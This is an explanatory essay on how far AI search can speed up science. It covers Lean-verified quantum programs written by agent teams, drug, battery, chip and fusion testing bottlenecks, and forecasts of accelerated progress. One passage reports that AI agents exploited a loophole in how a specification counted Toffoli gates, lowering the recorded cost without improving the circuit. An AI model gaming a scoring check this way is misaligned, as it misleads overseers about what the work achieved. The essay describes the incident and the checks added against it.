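The hardware could still estimate the distance between two hydrogen atoms in toluene as 2.44 ± 0.04 ångströms (ten-billionths of a meter), compared with the accepted value of 2.46 ± 0.01. Toluene is small enough for an ordinary computer to handle, and the estimate from one was 2.47 ± 0.01. Scientific American called the technique nascent and noted that it wasn't faster than classical methods.

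### Proof in place of a test

In November 2026, Google researchers published quantum programs that no existing computer can test (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026, *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*). Teams of Gemini 4 agents wrote the programs and proved in Lean that they are correct and what resources they need to run. Among the scientific simulations, the largest gain was for a program with 4,338 qubits. The number of values needed to describe its state has 1,306 digits.

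A proof can avoid this explosion because it follows the structure of the program instead of its possible states. For example, applying a basic quantum operation called the Hadamard gate twice returns a qubit to its original state. If a circuit does this to each of 4,000 qubits, a full simulation would need 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ numbers. The proof only has to multiply a 2-by-2 matrix by itself once and apply the general rule that gates on separate qubits don't affect each other.

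Shirobokov and colleagues used quantum Hoare logic. Each theorem states what must be true before a program runs and what will be true afterward, and the proof works backward from the end. For example, an ordinary program that adds 1 to a number x and then doubles it should return 2x + 2. To give that result, the number must have been x + 1 before the doubling and x before the addition. This proves the program correct for every x without running it. The quantum version replaces "true" and "false" with values between 0 and 1, because measurements on qubits have random results.

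The circuit's resource use is also proved. The totals for consecutive steps are added together, and where a circuit can take either of two branches, the one that uses more resources counts. In most of the tasks, resource use was measured as the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, which are especially resource-intensive on an error-corrected quantum computer.

The proved cost gives the search a graded score, which theorem proving usually lacks. Each team of agents organized its own work instead of following a fixed evolutionary loop. Teams could start from the best verified program on a shared wiki, and they discussed ideas with other teams at online conferences every four hours. On the scientific simulations, ideas from within a team accounted for 61% of the savings on average, conferences for 24% and the wiki for 15%.

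| Program | Best earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy loss of particles in fusion fuel | 5.42 million billion | 459,000 billion | 11.8 times |
| Light-driven reaction in a 47-atom molecule | 4.98 million billion | 606,000 billion | 8.2 times |
| Energy levels of an enzyme that breaks down drugs | 1,090 billion | 437 billion | 2.5 times |
| Arcsine function, used to load data | over 108 million | 370,000 | over 290 times |

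The fusion program simulates a fast alpha particle passing through hydrogen with 218 electrons. The fuel ignites only if such particles leave enough of their energy in it. The simulation repeats one block of operations many times, and the number of repeats depends on the strongest interaction it must allow for. The earlier program allowed for impossible states with many electrons at the same point. The new one uses the rule that at most two electrons can share a point, so it needs 12.8 times fewer repeats. Each repeat uses 42% more T gates, but the program needs 23% fewer qubits. Overall, the number of T gates multiplied by the number of qubits falls by a factor of almost 12.

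The arcsine result shows how testing and proof can work together. The agents first used circuits that a fast test could check in seconds, and reached a cost of 498,168, more than 200 times below the baseline. They then switched to Lean and reached 415,200 with circuits that the test could still have checked. Only the last step, an 11% reduction to 369,800, needed proof, because it used gates that the test couldn't handle. The fusion program, by contrast, had no such test.

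The size of the reductions depends on the baselines. For arcsine, Shirobokov and colleagues note that a more recent square-root circuit could cut the resources the baseline needs by up to a factor of three, which would leave a gain of about 100 times. For the enzyme, they made the comparison harder by adding recent improvements to the baseline, which roughly halved the resources it needs.

The agents also found loopholes. One was in how a specification counted Toffoli gates. Exploiting it lowered the recorded count without improving the circuit, and people had to revise the specification. An independent verifier checked that no agent had altered the theorem it was supposed to prove. A proof can establish that the program solves the equations to within the stated error, but not that the equations describe real fusion fuel.

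Quantum computers won't be able to run these programs soon, either. One run of the fusion program takes about 100 billion T gates, and the full calculation needs 500 runs. Shirobokov and colleagues cite a projection that early error-corrected machines will handle roughly a million operations.

### Software, chips and codes

Several technologies that a computer can score quickly matter to governments as well as companies. Software efficiency is the most immediate, because a faster program needs no new factory. It gets more work out of the same chips, which is especially valuable to anyone who can't buy more. Evidence for these gains includes Google's recovered data-center capacity, its faster training kernel, and Schrödinger's force fields. The gains were measured on working systems, but outsiders haven't repeated the measurements.

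Equivalence checking guards against errors in evolved chip logic. Google has put at least one evolved circuit into a TPU, but it hasn't published the savings. The score covers only the design, and the factory processes for making the chip are much harder to score.

In cryptography, computers can check both defenses and some kinds of attack. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that AI agents wrote more than three million lines of Lean proof for the core protections of Signal, a messaging app. The proofs extend down to the instructions that the processor executes. They can rule out many programming mistakes, but the security of such a system still depends on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard, which no evaluator can score by running a program.

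A sufficiently large quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve cryptography in wide use today, and circuits for modular inversion would perform one of the required steps. According to the Taiwanese report, Claude's search on the elliptic-curve task took about 53 hours, with only occasional human guidance. The evaluator ran on ordinary computers, so searches like this can reduce the size of the quantum computer needed for an attack before anyone has built one.

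## Which technologies must wait for physical tests, and can the wait be shortened?

Medicines, batteries, new chips and fusion reactors have to pass physical tests that no computer can yet replace. A computer can score part of the design work, but the deciding evidence comes from patients, worn-out battery cells, manufactured chips or a running reactor. The times and costs below are rough.

| Technology | What a computer can score | What needs a physical test | Time for the test | Cost of the test |
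|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | how well a molecule should bind to its target | whether it helps patients, and what harm it does | years | up to $1 billion for one large trial |
| Batteries | voltage, weight and heat flow | loss of capacity with use and age | months to years | modest per cell, but each cell ties up equipment |
| New chips | logic, and estimates of speed, area and power | manufacturing faults, true speed and reliability | 3 to 6 months per version | millions of dollars or more for an advanced chip |
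| Fusion reactors | forces on the magnets, shape of the plasma | turbulence at full scale, damage to the walls | years to build, then seconds or minutes per pulse | hundreds of millions of dollars to over $20 billion |

### From molecule to medicine

Computers have made early drug development much faster. A manager at Schrödinger, whose force fields AlphaEvolve sped up, told Novikov and colleagues that faster models let companies screen molecules in days instead of months. But the molecules that pass screening still have to be made and tested. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) gives days to weeks for synthesis, weeks to months for toxicity tests, years for clinical trials and decades for long-term observation. OpenAI puts the average for clinical trials at nearly 7.5 years.

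Most drugs that enter clinical trials are never approved. Wong, Siah and Lo analyzed more than 21,000 compounds and estimated an approval rate of 13.8%, as cited in Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence*. *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (Teslo, 2026) gives a figure of about 10%.

Rentosertib shows how long the last stages of drug development take even when AI does much of the design. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the drug's molecule and the protein it acts on. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. MedPath's *AI-Discovered Drug Rentosertib Shows Promising Phase IIa Results for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* describes a trial of 71 patients at 22 sites in China. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 milliliters more air than at the start, according to Insilico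 Medicine (2026). This result is encouraging, but it comes from fewer than 20 people because the trial divided its patients among four groups.

Insilico Medicine announced the start of the Phase 3 trial on July 7, 2026. Late-stage trials for this disease usually follow each patient for 52 weeks. The company also needs time to recruit patients, analyze the data and satisfy regulators, so approval will take well over a year even if the drug works.

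### Batteries, chips and reactors

A battery cell that takes an hour to charge and an hour to discharge gets through 12 cycles a day, so 1,000 cycles take 83 days. Running more cells side by side doesn't make any of them finish sooner. Cells also deteriorate while unused, and a car battery should last ten years or more. A computer can calculate much of a new cell's behavior on its first day, but the slow side reactions that wear it out are much harder to predict.

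Chips are unusual because a computer can check nearly everything about their logic before they are made. A factory then needs about three months to turn a blank wafer into finished circuits, and up to five for the most advanced processes. Packaging and testing add several weeks. If the chip has a fault, engineers may have to change the design, pay for new masks (the stencils that carry the circuit pattern) and wait again. In a 2024 survey by Siemens and Wilson Research Group, only 14% of chip projects got a working product from the first chips made.

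Most of the wait for a fusion reactor comes before the first test. ITER, an international reactor in southern France, has been under construction since 2010. Under the schedule its managers proposed in 2024, research would start in 2034 and full use of fusion fuel in 2039. Once a reactor is running, one pulse lasts only seconds or minutes, and a smaller machine can run many in a day. A search for better control software could therefore get plenty of physical scores from an existing reactor, while a search for a better reactor design might get one per decade.

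### Faster design or fewer failures

A project can't go faster than the parts that AI leaves alone. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies a formula from computer engineering called Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of the work becomes S times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/S)

If design takes 20% of a project and becomes 100 times as fast, the whole project becomes 1 / (0.8 + 0.002), or about 1.25, times as fast. Making design infinitely fast would add almost nothing, because the other 80% takes as long as before. Duraisamy guesses that AI could address 90% of the work in pure mathematics, which would limit the overall speedup to 10 times, but only 30% in commercial aviation, which would limit it to about 1.4 times. Airlines and manufacturers still have to build prototypes, fly them for thousands of hours, convince regulators and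 replace their fleets.

These percentages are guesses, and Duraisamy points out that they could change as AI improves. The formula also covers only one attempt, but most projects in these fields fail, so an AI system that prevents failures can save much more time than one that only speeds up design.

Suppose a team makes one attempt at a time, each attempt takes one year of design and four years of testing, and one attempt in five succeeds.

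| Change | Years per attempt | Chance of success | Average years to a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 in 5 | 25 |
| Design 100 times as fast | 4.01 | 1 in 5 | 20 |
| Tests twice as fast | 3 | 1 in 5 | 15 |
| Twice as many successes | 5 | 2 in 5 | 12.5 |
| Faster design and twice as many successes | 4.01 | 2 in 5 | 10 |

If the team can afford to run all its attempts at once, the higher success rate mostly saves money rather than time. At a success rate of 13.8%, about seven drugs enter trials for each one approved. Doubling the rate would halve that number, but the approved drug would still spend just as long in trials.

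Teslo uses osteoporosis to show that companies can have a good way to predict whether a drug will work and still stop investing because trials cost too much. Rats whose ovaries have been removed lose bone much as women do after menopause, and their responses to drugs predict women's unusually well. As a result, 83.7% of Phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Fractures are rare even among people at high risk, so a trial typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 participants and three to five years to record enough fractures, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion.

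### Better simulators and learned models

Simulators can replace some physical trial and error when engineers know the equations well. In 2022 Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network in a simulator to control a fusion machine's magnets, and the network then held real plasma in several chosen shapes. It had to control only the plasma's position, shape and current, which the simulator modeled well. The same simulator could not have predicted how reactor walls wear after five years.

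Where the equations are unknown or too slow to solve, researchers can train a model on past tests to predict the results of new ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts in seconds a protein structure that might once have taken a whole PhD to work out. Duraisamy estimates that producing the data AlphaFold learned from took perhaps 100,000 PhD-years. Few fields have comparable data. Teslo notes that most AI systems for drug development learn mainly from animals and from cells in dishes, which only partly resemble patients.

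A learned model has shortened physical tests of batteries. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and the Toyota Research Institute ran 124 commercial cells until they wore out, which took between 150 and 2,300 cycles. From data on the first 100 cycles, their model predicted a cell's total life with an average error of about 9%. In a later study, the researchers used early predictions to choose among 224 ways of charging a battery quickly. The search took 16 days, while testing every candidate until the cells wore out would have taken more than 500.

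The second study varied only how the cells were charged, so the model stayed close to its training data. An evolutionary search over new battery materials would move beyond that data. Suppose a model is trained on cells with 0%, 1% and 2% of some additive, which lasted 1,000, 1,100 and 1,200 cycles. A straight line through these points predicts 2,000 cycles at 10%. If more than 3% of the additive corrodes the electrode, the 10% cell might last only 200 cycles, but a search that relied on the model would rank it first and then try even more additive.

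This is an evaluator exploit that relies on missing data rather than a missing rule. Even without a search, predictions can go badly wrong on unfamiliar cases. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

Researchers can train several models and distrust any candidate for which the models' predictions differ. This keeps the search close to known designs, so it may miss a truly new battery. They can also physically test some of the most unfamiliar candidates and retrain the models on the results, but this brings back part of the wait.

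### Heat, robots and early signs

Engineers speed up ageing tests with heat, because most chemical reactions run faster when they are hot. For many kinds of chip failure, they use the formula

acceleration = exp[(E / k) × (1 / T_use − 1 / T_test)]

Temperatures are in kelvins, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E, the activation energy, describes how strongly the failure depends on temperature. For a chip that normally runs at 55°C and is tested at 125°C, the factor is about 78, using the common assumption of 0.7 electronvolts for the activation energy. A 1,000-hour test, which takes about six weeks, is then equivalent to nearly nine years of use.

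If the true activation energy is 0.5 electronvolts, the factor is only 22 and the same six weeks correspond to about two and a half years. Engineers can measure the activation energy by testing at several temperatures, but each kind of failure has its own activation energy. Heat can also cause failures that never happen in normal use and hide some that do. For example, a lithium battery charged in the cold can build up metallic lithium, which a hot test won't reveal.

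Automated laboratories run more tests at once and don't stop at night. The startup Periodic raised $300 million in 2025 to build physical laboratories. Meyer reports in *AI accelerating scientific discovery* that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that makes new materials, attempted 58 targets in 17 days. That is only about 3.4 a day, because baking a powder in a furnace takes a robot as long as it takes a person. With enough furnaces, a laboratory could try thousands of recipes a day, but a recipe that depends on an earlier result would still have to wait for that result.

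A-Lab's results were also disputed. Its team originally reported making 41 of the 58 materials, using software to identify each product from its X-ray pattern. Outside chemists re-examined the patterns and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials, partly because the software had misidentified known ones. Faster experiments help only if the laboratory can reliably identify what it has made.

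In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is an early indicator that stands in for the final outcome, as bone density does for fractures. Such indicators can change where companies invest. Teslo cites a 2015 study comparing blood cancers, where US regulators accept short-term surrogates in about 92% of approvals, with solid tumors, where they do so in about half. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment.

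But an indicator can improve without the patient getting better. In a four-year trial published in 1990, sodium fluoride raised bone density in the spine by 35% but didn't significantly reduce spinal fractures. Women taking it had about three times as many fractures elsewhere as women taking a placebo. The new bone was dense but weak. A search that scored drugs by bone density alone would have put fluoride near the top.

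People therefore have to run long trials before they can trust short ones. Bone density is now a better-supported indicator for osteoporosis drugs, but Teslo reports that getting it qualified for trials took a 12-year effort. Teslo attributes the difficulty mainly to obstacles outside the science: different sponsors held the data, nobody had much reason to pay for an indicator that all their competitors could use, and the regulatory process was slow and opaque.

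### How much will this slow AI down?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects physical tests to limit AI much less than these examples suggest. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicts that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He accepts that cells and animals "run at a fixed speed" and that some experiments have to follow one another, so he doesn't predict a century of progress in one year. But he argues that much of biology depends on about one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as gene editing, and that better thinking could have produced many of these discoveries sooner. For example, researchers had known about the bacterial CRISPR system for some 25 years before they repurposed it for gene editing.

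Amodei expects "a few tries" for drugs, with development taking about one year from start to finish. His forecast depends heavily on the one-year figure. Four tries in a row would take four years at that pace, but nearly 30 at today's average of nearly 7.5 years for trials alone.

The argument for shorter trials is that trials are long mostly because today's drugs barely work. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. When Amodei repeated the one-year figure in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (February 2026, according to Walker's *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*), Teslo replied that he was confusing a trial's chance of success with its speed. Recruiting 1,000 patients at ten sites takes the same time however good the drug is.

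Teslo is right about recruitment, but a more effective drug can shorten the wait for a trial's results. In a hypothetical trial of 5,000 people at risk of a fracture, half take a placebo, and 2% of the placebo group have a fracture each year. By a standard formula, the trial needs about 250 fractures for a good chance of detecting the effect of a drug that cuts the risk by 30%, which takes almost three years. If the drug cuts the risk by 60%, the trial needs only about 37 fractures, which takes just over six months.

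The case for shortening trials is strongest for an infection that is spreading quickly, as COVID was. It is weaker for diseases that already have decent drugs, because a new drug has to beat those instead of a placebo. Even if a drug works well, a short trial can't detect side effects that take five years to appear. Ageing is the hardest case. Amodei says it may need biological markers that a drug can't improve without slowing ageing itself. Such markers could be hard to find. Fluoride, for example, raised bone density in people with osteoporosis without reducing their spinal fractures.

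In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the broader forecast that a century's worth of technological progress will happen in less than a decade. By their estimate, this requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold over ten years. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in their conservative scenario, effort grows ten-million-fold after AI matches human researchers, so the allowance hardly affects their forecast.

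That calculation assumes more thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, but by Amdahl's law it sometimes can't. If physical work that thinking doesn't speed up takes more than a tenth of a project's time, no amount of thinking can make the whole project ten times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse respond that AI researchers could get more out of old data, spend the equivalent of millions of years planning the most informative experiments, and later use robots to run them. The battery study supports them here, since early prediction cut a search of more than 500 days to 16.

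They also argue that overall progress is an average across fields, so the slowest field doesn't determine it. If half of all fields advanced 20 times as fast and the other half 1.4 times, the average would be above ten. But that might not feel like a century of progress to someone waiting for a cure or a fusion plant, because those would be in the slower half.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the effects of AI to take decades. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, quoted in Second Thoughts, they see "hard limits to the speed of knowledge acquisition" wherever learning requires experiments on people or organizations. They compare AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in hours by playing itself, with self-driving cars, which have needed two decades of increasingly realistic driving. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*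 (2025), they add that an AI system can't remove such limits by improving its own design, because the limits lie outside the system.

They think many of these limits should stay, so the dispute is partly about values. Nobody can make a fracture happen sooner, but governments can decide how long a trial waits for permission to begin. Teslo reports that early trials start about twice as fast in Australia, where most need approval from an ethics committee but not from the regulator, as in the United States. That estimate comes from informal interviews. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, lists further administrative and biological delays, such as the 12 to 18 months it takes to get a grant and the months it takes to breed mice with the right genes.

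So far, the evidence from laboratories fits the slower view better. *Beyond the Desk* (2026) reports on visits to 12 scientific workplaces, where people used AI mostly for desk work. The scientists thought their experiments too valuable to risk on AI errors, and said AI lacked the practical knowledge that comes from handling equipment. In Asterisk's *AI After Drug Development*, a machine-learning researcher in the drug industry says the industry very rarely lacks interesting early ideas, but testing each one is enormously expensive. If so, a search that only proposes more candidates will lengthen the queue for testing.

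Amodei's forecasts and those of MacAskill and Moorhouse assume AI that can do nearly all of a researcher's thinking, so none of this refutes them. Rentosertib doesn't either, because older and much weaker systems designed it. A fairer test would be whether a drug designed by a current model works so well that its trial can stop early.
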